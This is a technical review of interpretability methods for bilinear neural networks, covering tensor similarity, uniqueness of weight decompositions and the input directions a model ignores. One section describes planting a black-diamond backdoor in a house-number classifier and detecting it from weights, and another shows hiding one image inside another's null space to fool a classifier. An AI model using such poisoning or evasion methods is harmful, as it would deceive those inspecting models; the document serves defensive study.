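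The plain and Gaussian versions of the similarity can give different scores. The functions x₁² and x₂² have a plain similarity of 0, because their matrices have no nonzero entries in the same position. Their Gaussian similarity is ⅓, which is positive because neither function is ever negative. The recursion printed for stacks leaves out the trace terms, so for deeper models the score isn't exactly a Gaussian average.

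Real inputs aren't Gaussian, so the researchers tested how much this matters. For each of nine input distributions, they trained five small bilinear models to find the position of the second-highest of four numbers. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the models' actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including one in which the four numbers were correlated with each other.

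The exception was a distribution in which the last number was always −10. There the correlation was 0.61. Such a model never needs to choose the last position, so many of its weights hardly affect the answer, but tensor similarity counts them all the same. (Several models were also poor at the task. A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, so those trained on distributions symmetric about zero were right only about half the time or less.)

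### Detecting a backdoor

The main experiment used the backdoored house-number classifier, which had a single bilinear layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it first on clean images, then on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper-right corner and the label "9". The backdoor worked on 96% of images with the diamond. Accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so a standard test would have given little reason for suspicion.

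The researchers compared checkpoints from before and after the backdoor training. They took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods. A larger number means a clearer separation:

| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, by cosine similarity | 0.15 |
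| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors, for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond shows the change most clearly, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity did best among the methods that don't require this. Its advantage over comparing the weight matrices directly is modest, probably because the checkpoints came from one training run and so had their hidden units in the same order. It's also unclear how much separation harmless further training would have produced, so 0.24 can't serve as an alarm threshold.

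The figure for the digit 9 uses only the slice of the tensor that produces the score for 9. An investigator wouldn't know in advance which digit the attacker had chosen, but with only ten outputs, they could easily compare all the slices.

Even so, the method needs an earlier checkpoint for comparison, which someone who downloads a model that had the backdoor from the start may not have. An independently trained clean model could be used instead, but it would also differ for harmless reasons. The score also doesn't show what changed. The slices can show that the digit 9 is affected, but not that the trigger is a black diamond in the corner. For a single bilinear layer, a natural next step would be to subtract the two models' interaction matrices for the digit 9 and look at the eigenvectors of the difference.

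### Forgetting, arithmetic and language

In a second experiment with house numbers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time until it had learned all ten. As a control, to check the effect of harmless training, they continued training on all ten digits. Finally, they removed the 9s from the training data, which made the model forget them, and put them back.

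Tensor similarity clearly separated the checkpoints trained with 9s from those trained without them. In the slice for the digit 9, the checkpoints that had forgotten the 9s resembled those from before the model had seen any, and both groups had a similarity of about zero to the rest. The control stage remained similar to the stage before it, so the low scores were not just an effect of more training. Comparisons of outputs and of weight matrices showed the same pattern much less clearly.

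The researchers also trained a second model from different random weights. They subtracted its tensor from before it learned 9s from its tensor after, to get the change. The similarity between this change and the first model fell when the 9s were removed and recovered when they returned. Tensor similarity could detect this even though the two models' hidden units had no common order, whereas a comparison of weight matrices needs one.

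In the arithmetic experiment, a single bilinear layer learned to add numbers modulo 113. It learned the training examples almost immediately, but its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect only much later, a pattern known as grokking. Tensor similarity showed three periods, which correspond to the initial weights, memorisation and the final solution. The tensor kept changing after accuracy on new examples became perfect, while the model was still settling on the frequencies it uses to represent numbers. The loss was also still falling, so tensor similarity wasn't the only sign that learning had not finished.

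The largest model was the transformer with two layers of bilinear attention, trained on about four billion tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset. Across 101 checkpoints, the other measures separated only the earliest ones from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several periods with sharp transitions between them. The model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens also changed through most of training, which suggests that at least some of these transitions are real. But the researchers did not work out what the model learned at each transition, so the experiment shows little beyond the fact that the method can run on a small transformer.

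### Do differences on random inputs matter?

A critic of tensor similarity objected that, for a language model, random inputs are more like random strings than sentences, so much of the measured difference between two models could come from how they handle gibberish. The concern grows with the degree of the polynomial. If x is a standard Gaussian number, the average square of x is 1, while the average square of x⁸ is 2,027,025. In the Gaussian version, the score of a deep model could therefore depend mostly on rare, very large inputs.

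One of the researchers replied that he regards sensitivity to random strings as an advantage. He also noted that the definition allows a different metric, which determines how much each direction counts, and that this metric could be based on the covariance of the data of interest. This is easy for the plain score, because the recursion can start from the covariance matrix instead of the identity matrix.

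The first part of the reply is convincing for backdoors, since an attacker can choose a meaningless string as a trigger. It is less convincing for judging whether two models have learned the same grammar. Using a covariance matrix would help there, but it would make the score depend on data again.

### Does the function determine its parts?

Tensor similarity compares whole functions, but someone who wants to interpret individual hidden units also needs to know whether different units could compute the same function. The tensor of a bilinear layer is a sum with one term per hidden unit, and each term is the outer product of three vectors, d, l and r. This sum is called a CP decomposition. A matrix is also a sum of outer products, each of two vectors, but if the sum has more than one term, there are always other ways to split the matrix. For tensors with three or more indices, the decomposition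 can be unique.

The best-known condition for uniqueness is due to Joseph Kruskal, from 1977. It uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, which is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. (Ordinary rank only requires one such set.) Suppose a tensor with three indices is a sum of h terms, and arrange the vectors for each index as the columns of a matrix. If the Kruskal ranks of the three matrices satisfy

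k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2h + 2,

then h is the smallest possible number of terms, and the decomposition is unique except for the order and scaling of the vectors. With m indices, the sum of the Kruskal ranks must be at least 2h + m − 1.

The layer that computes x₁² + x₂² by squaring each input has two units. The input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have Kruskal rank 2 and fill two of the three positions. The output weights have Kruskal rank 1 because there is only one output. The total is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, but the condition requires 6, so it doesn't apply, and we have already seen that squaring the sum and the difference can compute the same function. If we add a second output, x₁² − x₂², the Kruskal rank of the output weights rises to 2, the total rises to 6, and the decomposition is unique. The sum and difference no longer work because no combination of (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² gives x₁² − x₂². Several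 outputs together can therefore determine units that no single output determines.

Unlike eigenvectors, the vectors don't have to be at right angles. Three input directions in a plane, 120° apart, satisfy the condition if the units cube their inputs and have linearly independent output weights. If the units square their inputs instead, the condition fails.

Kruskal's condition also fails for the house-number classifier in the backdoor experiment. The classifier has 256 hidden units, so the Kruskal ranks would have to add up to at least 514. But each unit reads from 128 numbers and contributes to ten outputs, so the ranks add up to at most 128 + 128 + 10 = 266. This doesn't prove that other decompositions exist, because the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Even if the condition held, it would apply to the tensor before symmetrisation, and the function determines only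 the symmetrised tensor.

Kruskal's proof also did not show how to find the decomposition. Until recently, an efficient algorithm, usually credited to Robert Jennrich, was known only for the special case in which two of the Kruskal ranks equal h. *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, 2026) gives an algorithm that works for every tensor meeting the condition, although it can be very slow. The algorithm searches for combinations of the tensor's slices that have unusually low rank. Geometrically, these combinations are points where hyperplanes intersect, each perpendicular to one of the unknown vectors. The points determine the hyperplanes, which give one set of vectors, and Jennrich's method can then find the others.

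For a tensor of size n, the algorithm's running time is n raised to a power that grows in proportion to k, where k is at most the smallest Kruskal rank. It is efficient when k is small, but nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm exists for all cases. Bhargava and colleagues add that checking Kruskal's condition is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it in general. A trained model's weights already provide one decomposition, so the algorithm would be useful mainly for finding out whether a simpler one exists.

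### Uniqueness in deeper networks

Mathematicians have studied the same question for polynomial networks, in which each layer multiplies by a matrix and then applies a polynomial to every entry. A bilinear layer with L = R is such a layer, with squaring as the polynomial. If each unit raises its input to a fixed power, one can always reorder the units, or rescale a unit's input and undo this at its output, without changing the function. The network is identifiable if no other changes preserve the function, for all weights except a set of measure zero. A weaker definition allows finitely many alternatives beyond these changes.

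In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) proved that a deep network of this kind is identifiable in the weaker sense if every pair of neighbouring layers is, under slightly stricter conditions on their widths. In particular, squaring is enough if no layer is wider than the one before it and every layer has at least two units. They conjecture that typical weights are in fact unique.

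Their example shows why the word "typical" is necessary. One network computes the polynomials (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)² by squaring x₁ and x₂, taking the sum and difference, and squaring again. Another starts with (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² and combines them into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂. Squaring these gives the first polynomial and 4x₁²x₂², and subtracting gives the second. Every pair of neighbouring layers is unique in both networks, but the networks are not equivalent. They compute the same function, yet their tensor similarity is about 0.41 when computed with the Gram recursion.

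Trained networks may not be typical either. Usevich and colleagues show that if a network has one more unit than it needs in any hidden layer, infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function. In the simplest case, a unit's output weights are all zero, so its input weights can be anything. People usually train networks with more units than the task requires, and weight decay pushes unneeded weights towards zero, so this exception could be common.

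Other polynomials can remove the freedom to rescale. Chang and Hendi (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*, proved that for almost every polynomial of high enough degree, the weights are unique up to reordering unless some unit is inactive or duplicates another. The theorem requires a degree of at least 10w² − 9w + 4, where w is the largest width before the output layer. This is 914 for a width of 10 and 162,692 for a width of 128. Reusing weights can lower the required degree. *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) proves that in networks that apply the same filter across a group of symmetries, such as shifts or rotations, the weights are unique up to rescaling at every depth and for every degree of two or more.

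Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also reduce the ways to change the weights without changing the function. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) studies networks with skip connections in which every layer has the same width. With a squaring activation and no biases, typical weights are unique except that flipping the signs of all of a unit's input weights leaves the function unchanged. For almost every polynomial activation of degree five or more, typical weights are completely unique. Reordering the units no longer preserves the function, because the skip connection adds each unit's output to a particular coordinate of the input.

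Transformers also have skip connections, but their feed-forward layers place the output matrix D between the hidden units and the skip connection. Within each layer of a bilinear transformer, one can therefore still reorder, rescale and swap as before. Between layers, the skip connections reduce the gauge freedom from a separate matrix M for each connection to a single M for the whole network, which the embedding and unembedding matrices absorb.

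## Which input directions does a model ignore, and how are they found?

Different inputs can produce the same output, just as different weights can compute the same function. A model ignores a direction v if adding any multiple of v to any input leaves the output unchanged. If we can see from the weights of an insurer's model that it ignores age, we know that changing only a customer's age will never change the price, without having to test this on customers.

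Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, apply this definition to any function, linear or not. They prove that the ignored directions form a subspace, so a function that ignores two directions also ignores every linear combination of them. A short list of directions can therefore describe all the ignored ones.

### From a matrix to a network

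A linear model Wx ignores an input direction v when Wv = 0, because adding av to the input changes the output by aWv. These directions make up the null space of W. The singular value decomposition gives a basis for it, consisting of the input directions with a singular value of zero and any left over because W has more columns than rows. With n inputs and r nonzero singular values, the model ignores n − r independent directions. A linear classifier that turns 784 pixels into ten scores therefore ignores at least 774 independent directions, whatever its weights.

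Any function that starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, as ordinary neural networks do, ignores that matrix's null space, because adding a null-space vector to the input doesn't change the product. Li and Short call this a partial null space, since later layers may discard more directions. They also prove that every function can be written with a linear first step whose null space contains all its ignored directions. But the proof builds this step from the ignored directions, so it doesn't help to find them. For multilinear models, there is a direct test for whether a direction is ignored.

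### Hiding one image in another

Li and Short used a null space to fool a classifier of handwritten digits. Their ReLU network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and ten outputs. Its first weight matrix has only 32 rows, so the matrix's null space has at least 752 dimensions, all of which the network ignores. They split a cover image and a hidden image each into a part inside the null space and a part at right angles to it. Then they dimmed the hidden image's right-angle part to a fifth of its brightness and added it to the cover's null-space part.

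In one example, the cover was a 7 and the hidden image was a 2. The combined image looked like a 7 with some noise, but the network classified it as a 2 with 99.9% confidence. In another, the cover was a picture of trousers and the hidden image was a shirt. A network trained on clothes classified the combined image as a shirt with only 86.4% confidence. It gave the same confidence for the dimmed shirt alone, which confirms that the trousers had no effect.

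This is the reverse of an adversarial example, since a large change to the image has no effect. Training on the doctored images cannot fix this, because a matrix with 32 rows and 784 columns always has a null space of at least 752 dimensions.

Convolutional networks are harder to fool by changing an input along ignored directions. A 3 × 3 filter without padding turns a 28 × 28 image into a 26 × 26 one, so it usually ignores 784 − 676 = 108 directions. But a layer with six filters ignores only the directions that all six ignore, and usually there are none.

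The bilinear image classifiers discussed earlier also begin with a matrix that has fewer rows than columns, so they ignore some input directions too. The digit classifier of Pearce and colleagues ignores at least 784 − 512 = 272, and the house-number classifier of Dooms and colleagues ignores at least 1,024 − 256 = 768. The same trick should work on both, and probably better on the second, because it discards a larger share of the image.

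### The test for a bilinear layer

The i-th output of a bilinear layer is xᵀQᵢx, where Qᵢ is its interaction matrix. Adding av to the input turns this into

xᵀQᵢx + 2a xᵀQᵢv + a² vᵀQᵢv.

The output stays the same for every a only if the terms in a and a² are both zero. The first is zero for every x only if Qᵢv = 0, and then the second is zero too. So the layer ignores v exactly when Qᵢv = 0 for every output i. We can find all such directions by stacking the interaction matrices vertically and computing the null space of the resulting matrix.

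Take a layer with the outputs y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)² and y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)x₃. Its interaction matrices are

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Q₂ | (0, 0, ½) | (0, 0, ½) | (½, ½, 0) |

Q₁v = 0 requires v₁ + v₂ = 0, and Q₂v = 0 also requires v₃ = 0. The only ignored direction is therefore (1, −1, 0), up to scaling. For instance, the inputs (2, 3, 4) and (12, −7, 4) both give the outputs 25 and 20. The layer does not ignore (0, 0, 1), even though that input makes both outputs zero, because adding it to (1, 0, 0) changes y₂ from 0 to 1.

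With many outputs, the stack becomes very tall. The matrix G = Σᵢ Qᵢ² has only one row per input dimension, and it has the same null space as the stack because vᵀGv is the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors Qᵢv. In the example, G has eigenvalues 4.5, 0.5 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1, 0).

**The interaction matrices have to be symmetric for their null spaces to identify the ignored directions.** Suppose a layer adds two hidden units that compute x₁x₂ and −x₂x₁. Its output is always zero, so it ignores every direction. But multiplying out the weights gives a matrix M with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), whose null space contains only the zero vector. Symmetrising M gives the zero matrix, whose null space contains every direction.

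An unsymmetrised matrix can also make an important input look irrelevant. If the layer computes x₁x₂ and M has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), then M sends (1, 0) to zero, although the output depends on x₁. Without symmetrising, we have to check both Mv = 0 and Mᵀv = 0. If both hold for every output, the layer ignores v. It may also ignore directions that fail this check, as the cancelling units show.

### What a bias changes

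Adding a constant to a linear model's output doesn't change which directions the model ignores, but biases inside a bilinear layer can change which directions it ignores, because they add linear terms. Each output then has the form xᵀQx + c·x + k, and the layer ignores a direction v only if Qv = 0 and c·v = 0 for every output.

If we use the lengthened input (1, x), the appended 1 never changes, so an ignored direction must have the form (0, v). We therefore delete the column for the constant from each interaction matrix before stacking them. Skipping this step can give a wrong result. For example, y = (x₁ − 1)² has a lengthened interaction matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which sends (1, 1) to zero. That vector represents the input x₁ = 1, where y is zero, but it isn't an ignored direction because y depends on x₁.

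A bias can also prevent a cancellation. If the first of the two cancelling units has a bias of 1 on its second factor, the layer computes x₁(x₂ + 1) − x₂x₁ = x₁ and no longer ignores x₁. The layer still ignores directions that L and R both send to zero, even with biases, because these directions don't depend on a cancellation.

### The test for a deep model

A deep multilinear model has a symmetrised tensor A with n input slots. If we add av to the input and multiply out, the output becomes

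A(x, …, x) + na A(v, x, …, x) + terms with v in two or more slots.

The model ignores a direction v exactly when putting v into a single slot of A gives the zero tensor. If it does, every term except the first disappears from the expansion of A(x + av, …, x + av), so the output doesn't depend on a. Conversely, if the model ignores v, the term linear in a must vanish, so A(v, x, …, x) = 0 for every x. By polarisation, only the zero symmetric tensor computes the zero polynomial, so contracting A with v gives zero.

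We can again check this condition with a small matrix. Let G be the Gram matrix of A's slices, so that G_jk is the inner product of the slices for inputs j and k. Then vᵀGv is the squared norm of A contracted with v, so the ignored directions are the null space of G. If the input has an appended 1, we first delete the constant's row and column from G. For the house-number classifier, G has only about a million entries.

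Computing G exactly requires the fully symmetrised tensor, whereas Dooms and colleagues compute their Gram matrices by symmetrising each layer separately. The model ignores every direction in the null space of such a matrix, but it may ignore others too.

For example, let the first layer compute x₁², x₁x₂, x₂² and x₃², and let the second combine them into

x₁² · x₂² − (x₁x₂)² + (x₃²)².

The first two terms cancel, so the model computes x₃⁴ and ignores x₁ and x₂. But the Gram matrix computed layer by layer is diagonal, with entries ⅜, ⅜ and 1, so it shows no ignored directions. Full symmetrisation would make those entries 0, 0 and 1.

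Derivatives avoid this problem. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The model ignores v exactly when J(x)v = 0 for every x. Since J(x)v is a polynomial in x, it is either zero everywhere or nonzero at almost every point. We can therefore compute J at random points, stack the tables and take the null space. Each new point almost surely rules out at least one more dimension until only ignored directions remain, so we need at most as many points as there are inputs. In the example, J(x) = (0, 0, 4x₃³), and one random point is enough. This method requires running the model, but on random vectors instead of data.

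### Nearly ignored directions

The widths of a model's layers can force it to ignore some input directions. Apart from these, the singular values of trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so researchers look for directions with very small singular values and have to decide what counts as small.

One common rule for deciding which directions count as ignored uses their share of the sum of squared singular values, sometimes called the energy. *SiNGER* (2025), a paper on training one vision transformer to imitate another, approximates each feed-forward layer by a matrix and treats the directions with the smallest singular values as its null space. Such a matrix may have no exact null space, so the paper also measures how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach a chosen share of the energy.

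The number of directions that count as nearly ignored depends on the share of energy chosen as the threshold. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, the first two account for 99.2% of the energy. The last two directions therefore count as nearly ignored at a threshold of 99%, but only the last one does at 99.9%.

Pattichis and Pattichis (2024), in *Understanding Neural Network Systems for Image Analysis Using Vector Spaces*, used the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value instead. They divided a layer's inputs into a signal space, which the weights respond to, and a rejected space, which is the null space. In a single-layer digit classifier with 92% accuracy, the ratio was 7.22, and the weakest of the ten signal directions looked mostly like noise. They also examined a layer of ResNet18, a much deeper convolutional network that they had trained to classify digits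 with 99% accuracy. The layer's 4,096 filters, each 3 × 3 pixels, had a ratio of only 1.07. Together, the filters respond about equally to every pattern of nine pixels, so the layer doesn't come close to ignoring any of them.

For the single-layer classifier, they also took the average image of each digit and removed the part that the weights respond to. For 0 and 8, the digit appeared dark in the remainder, which they read as a sign that the weights had captured it. For most other digits, including 1, a strong image of the digit remained. They suggest this happens because the network cannot recognise a digit that has shifted position. But a visible digit in the remainder doesn't prove that the classifier is missing something it needs. In Li and Short's experiments, the ignored part of an image also looked like a digit to a person.

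**A direction with a small singular value can still have a large effect on the output.** A direction with a singular value of 0.1 contributes more than one with a singular value of 10 if the inputs are a thousand times as large along it. Changing an input's units can also change which directions count as negligible. To allow for this, we can multiply W by the square root of the data's covariance matrix before decomposing it. But then a direction can count as negligible either because the model barely responds to it or because the data hardly vary along it, and the decomposition no longer shows which.

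For multilinear models, the effect also depends on the rest of the input. If v has length 1 and contracting the symmetrised tensor with v leaves a tensor of norm ε, then adding av to x changes the output by at most

ε((|x| + |a|)ⁿ − |x|ⁿ).

If ε = 0.01, |x| = 3 and a = 1, the limit is 0.07 for a single bilinear layer (n = 2) and about 590 for a stack of three (n = 8). Real changes may be far smaller, but a small ε doesn't guarantee a small change in a deep model's output unless the inputs are small as well.

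### Directions the data never visit

A direction can also seem irrelevant because the data don't vary along it. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight has no effect on the model's output for those images. But if the weight isn't zero, the model doesn't ignore the pixel, and making it white can change the output.

In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the two notions differ in trained image classifiers. They applied the singular value decomposition to each layer's inputs and outputs on real data. They then projected the layer's weights onto the strongest of these directions, keeping just enough to limit the accuracy loss to about 0.1 percentage points per projection. The layer's utilisation is the remaining rank as a share of the largest possible rank.

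| Model trained on ImageNet photographs | Average rank of the original weights | Average utilisation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after projection and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 94% | 35% | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 81% | 20% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| ResNet50 | 99% | 60% | 80.1% | 79.4% |

From their weights alone, these models seem to use nearly all the available dimensions, but on real data the two vision transformers need about a third and a fifth of them. Utilisation also depends on the task, and was higher for networks trained to distinguish 100 kinds of object than for those trained to distinguish ten. It was 69% for a vision transformer pretrained on other images and 35% for one trained only on ImageNet.

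These results are useful for making models smaller, but the projected weights describe the original model only on data like those used for the projection. If someone has planted a backdoor, a projection that uses only clean images may remove the model's response to the trigger. The smaller model would then be safe from the backdoor, but examining its weights would not reveal that the original has one.

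Training can make the two notions agree. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, studied networks trained with weight decay. Let W be any weight matrix that the network multiplies by a vector, hᵢ that vector for the i-th of N training examples, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to hᵢ. When training has fully converged, so that the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero,

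WᵀW = −(1/(Nλ)) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. If v is at right angles to every hᵢ, multiplying both sides by v gives WᵀWv = 0, so Wv = 0. In other words, the layer ignores every direction that its training inputs never visit. The theorem also covers the matrices L and R of a bilinear layer.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the formula on ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. At the end of training, the two sides of the formula were highly correlated in every layer. This supports the formula as a whole, but doesn't directly test whether the weights along unvisited directions had reached zero.

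A model can take a long time to start ignoring a direction that is absent from its training inputs. The loss gradient along that direction is zero, so only weight decay changes the weights there. With ordinary gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001, each step shrinks them by one part in a million, so halving them takes about 700,000 steps. Without weight decay, they keep their random starting values.

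Directions along which training inputs rarely vary are riskier, because a few unusual examples can leave large weights there. Pearce and colleagues used such weights to fool a digit classifier by drawing on pixels near the edge of the image. Training with random noise removed those weights, probably because noisy images vary in all directions, so training can reduce the weights along directions that carry no useful information.

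### Null spaces as a warning sign

If a network discards most of an input, the input might be unlike anything the network was trained on. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, used this idea to detect outliers. For each layer, they divided the length of the part of the input outside the layer's null space by the length of the whole input. They added this ratio to the training loss and used it after training to decide whether an image belonged to an unknown class.

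Tests of the method used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A large convolutional network turned each photograph into 64 numbers, and a small network with 32 hidden units classified them. In the main test, the small network learned five of the classes and had to recognise images from the other five as outliers. The test covered all 252 ways of choosing the five classes. Adding the ratio to the loss barely affected classification accuracy. The detector did better than several methods designed to detect outliers, but worse than three others, including one that only measures the distance to the nearest training examples.

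Even this result may be too favourable, because the large network had been trained on all ten classes, including those treated as unknown. The paper's description of the method is also inconsistent. The loss as printed makes the ratio small for training images, but the detector treats a small ratio as a sign of an outlier.

In *Quantifying Overfitting*, Rezaei and Sabokrou (2023) used the null space to look for overfitting. They fed test images to a classifier and measured two angles at its last layer: the angle between an image's activations and the weights for the correct class, and the angle between those activations and the null space of the weights for all the other classes. They reported a distinct pattern in overfitted models. But they describe a very small first angle as a sign of overfitting in one place and of its absence in another, so it is hard to know how to use the measure.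 They also cite Idnani and colleagues, who treated activations that fall into a null space as a cause of failure on unfamiliar data, and improved generalisation by changing the training to reduce them.

*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) used the length of a network's internal representation to judge which parts of an input the network uses. The reasoning is that inputs with familiar features produce long representations, while inputs without any produce representations close to zero.

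A network does not necessarily ignore an input whose representation is zero. If the first layer's weight matrix sends an input z to zero, adding z to another input x leaves the output unchanged. Cook and colleagues claim the same when z produces activations in the null space of any layer, but this can fail for later layers because the activations of x + z are generally not the sum of the activations of x and z. For example, a ReLU unit turns −1 into 0, which every later matrix sends to zero, but adding −1 to an input of 2 changes the unit's output from 2 to 1.

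## Which inputs does a weight tensor send to zero, and how hard are they to find?

The null space of a linear model contains every input the model sends to zero, and these are also the directions it ignores. In a multilinear model, the two sets differ. We can find the ignored directions with linear algebra, but to find the nonzero inputs that make every output 0, we have to solve a system of polynomial equations. Probably no fast method works for every such system.

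For a bilinear layer without biases, let B(u, v) be the vector with entries uᵀQᵢv, where Qᵢ is the interaction matrix of output i. The layer computes B(x, x). It ignores a direction v if Qᵢv = 0 for every i. An input v gives zero output under the weaker condition that vᵀQᵢv = 0 for every i, which is one quadratic equation per output. Most inputs that meet this condition are not ignored directions.

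### Inputs that do nothing by themselves

The outputs y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁x₃ of a layer depend on every input direction, because Q₁v = (v₂, v₁, 0)/2 and Q₂v = (v₃, 0, v₁)/2 are both zero only if v is zero. But both outputs are zero on the whole plane x₁ = 0 and on the line x₂ = x₃ = 0.

The plane and the line together don't form a subspace, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are both zero inputs, but their sum, (1, 1, 0), gives the outputs 1 and 0. A short list of directions can therefore describe everything a model ignores, but not everything it sends to zero.

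Adding a zero input v to another input x can change the output. If we add av to x, the a² term is zero but the term 2a B(x, v) remains, so the output changes in proportion to a. In the example, the input (2, 3, 4) gives the outputs 6 and 8. Adding (0, 1, 0) to it changes the outputs to 8 and 8, and adding (0, 10, 0) instead changes them to 26 and 8.

Some zero inputs are worth knowing about because they have an effect only in combination with something else. The sentiment features in Pearce and colleagues' negation circuit are nearly an example of this in a trained model, since they had little effect without a word such as "not".

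Some zero inputs are easy to find from the separate weight matrices. Since the layer computes D(Lx ⊙ Rx), any v with Lv = 0 or Rv = 0 gives zero. In the example, both rows of L are (1, 0, 0), which gives the plane, and the rows of R are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which give the line. More generally, v gives zero if at least one of the two factors is zero in every hidden unit. If the layer has fewer hidden units than inputs, such a nonzero v always exists. But in transformers the hidden layer is usually wider than the input, so this shortcut typically doesn't work.

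### One output

With a single output, the eigenvectors give the zero inputs directly. The output is Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)², so it is zero when the terms with positive eigenvalues cancel those with negative ones. For example, if unit eigenvectors e₊ and e₋ have eigenvalues 3 and −1, then e₊ ± √3·e₋ are both zero inputs, because 3 × 1² − 1 × (√3)² = 0. In the digit classifier that Pearce and colleagues trained, the strongest eigenvalues for the digit 5 were 0.14 and −0.18, so e₊ + 0.88e₋ gives that digit a score of about zero.

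If all the nonzero eigenvalues of Q have the same sign, the terms can't cancel, so the sum is zero only when every term is zero. This happens when x is at right angles to every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. The zero inputs are then exactly the null space of Q, which is the set of ignored directions. For example, x₁² + x₂² is zero only when both inputs are zero.

A classifier only compares scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning. But if we subtract the interaction matrix for 8 from the one for 3, the inputs that the difference sends to zero are the images that score equally as a 3 and as an 8.

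We can also compute how far a given input x₀ is from the nearest tie. The nearest point has the form x = (I + μQ)⁻¹x₀, where Q is now the difference between the two classes' matrices and μ is a number that a computer can normally find by bisection. With the eigenvalues 3 and −1, the input e₊ + e₋ gives an output of 2, and the nearest tie is about 0.683e₊ + 1.183e₋, at a distance of 0.37. No smaller change to the input can reverse the comparison. This guarantee is exact and follows from the weights, but it covers only one pair of classes and one input at a time.

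### Counting equations and unknowns

With m outputs and n inputs, a zero input must satisfy m quadratic equations. If v is a solution, so is every multiple of v, which leaves n − 1 numbers to choose. A classical theorem guarantees a nonzero solution whenever m is less than n, provided that v may have complex entries. If m = n − 1, there are typically 2ᵐ solutions, counting all multiples of a vector as one.

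Inputs such as pixel brightnesses must be real numbers, and equations with nonzero complex solutions may have no nonzero real ones. For example, the single equation x₁² + x₂² + x₃² = 0 has the complex solution (1, i, 0), but its only real solution is zero.

Real solutions are common when the coefficients are random. *Solving systems of Random Equations via First and Second-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Montanari and Subag, 2023) reviews what is known about systems of m equations in n unknowns with independent Gaussian coefficients and no constant or linear terms. As n grows, the probability of a real solution approaches 1 for every m up to n − 1. At m = n − 1, the number of real solutions is about the square root of the number of complex ones. For ten quadratic equations in eleven unknowns, about 32 of the 1,024 complex solutions are real.

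An image classifier with ten outputs and hundreds of inputs has far more unknowns than equations, so we should expect it to send many nonzero inputs to zero unless the signs of its eigenvalues prevent this. A feed-forward layer in a transformer has as many outputs as inputs, and without biases it typically sends no nonzero input to zero, not even a complex one.

Biases change the number of solutions. The equations are again purely quadratic in the lengthened input (1, x), but a solution corresponds to an actual input only if its first entry is nonzero and so can be rescaled to 1. For example, the output x₁² − 1 has the lengthened solutions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which represent x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1.

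### How hard is the worst case?

*Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) proves that deciding whether a system of equations xᵀAᵢx = 0 has a nonzero solution is NP-hard over both the real and the complex numbers. An algorithm that always decided this in polynomial time, with a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, would also give polynomial-time algorithms for many well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

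Their proof turns one of these puzzles into quadratic equations. The puzzle is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Each point i gets an unknown xᵢ and a helper yᵢ, and all points share an unknown z. The equations

xᵢyᵢ = z², yᵢz = xᵢ², xᵢz = yᵢ²

rule out z = 0 for any nonzero solution. After rescaling so that z = 1, they force xᵢ³ = 1. Each xᵢ is then one of the three complex cube roots of 1, which stand for the three colours. For two linked points, xᵢ² + xᵢxⱼ + xⱼ² is 0 if the colours differ and 3xᵢ² if they match. Setting the sum of these expressions over each point's neighbours to zero forbids matches. For a network of v points, this gives 4v equations in 2v + 1 unknowns.

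To get real solutions, Hillar and Lim split each complex unknown into two real ones. One four-point example becomes 35 equations in 35 real unknowns, and its six solutions correspond to the six valid colourings. Adding one more link makes a valid colouring impossible and leaves no nonzero solution. One could therefore build a bilinear layer that sends a nonzero input to zero only when that input encodes a valid colouring.

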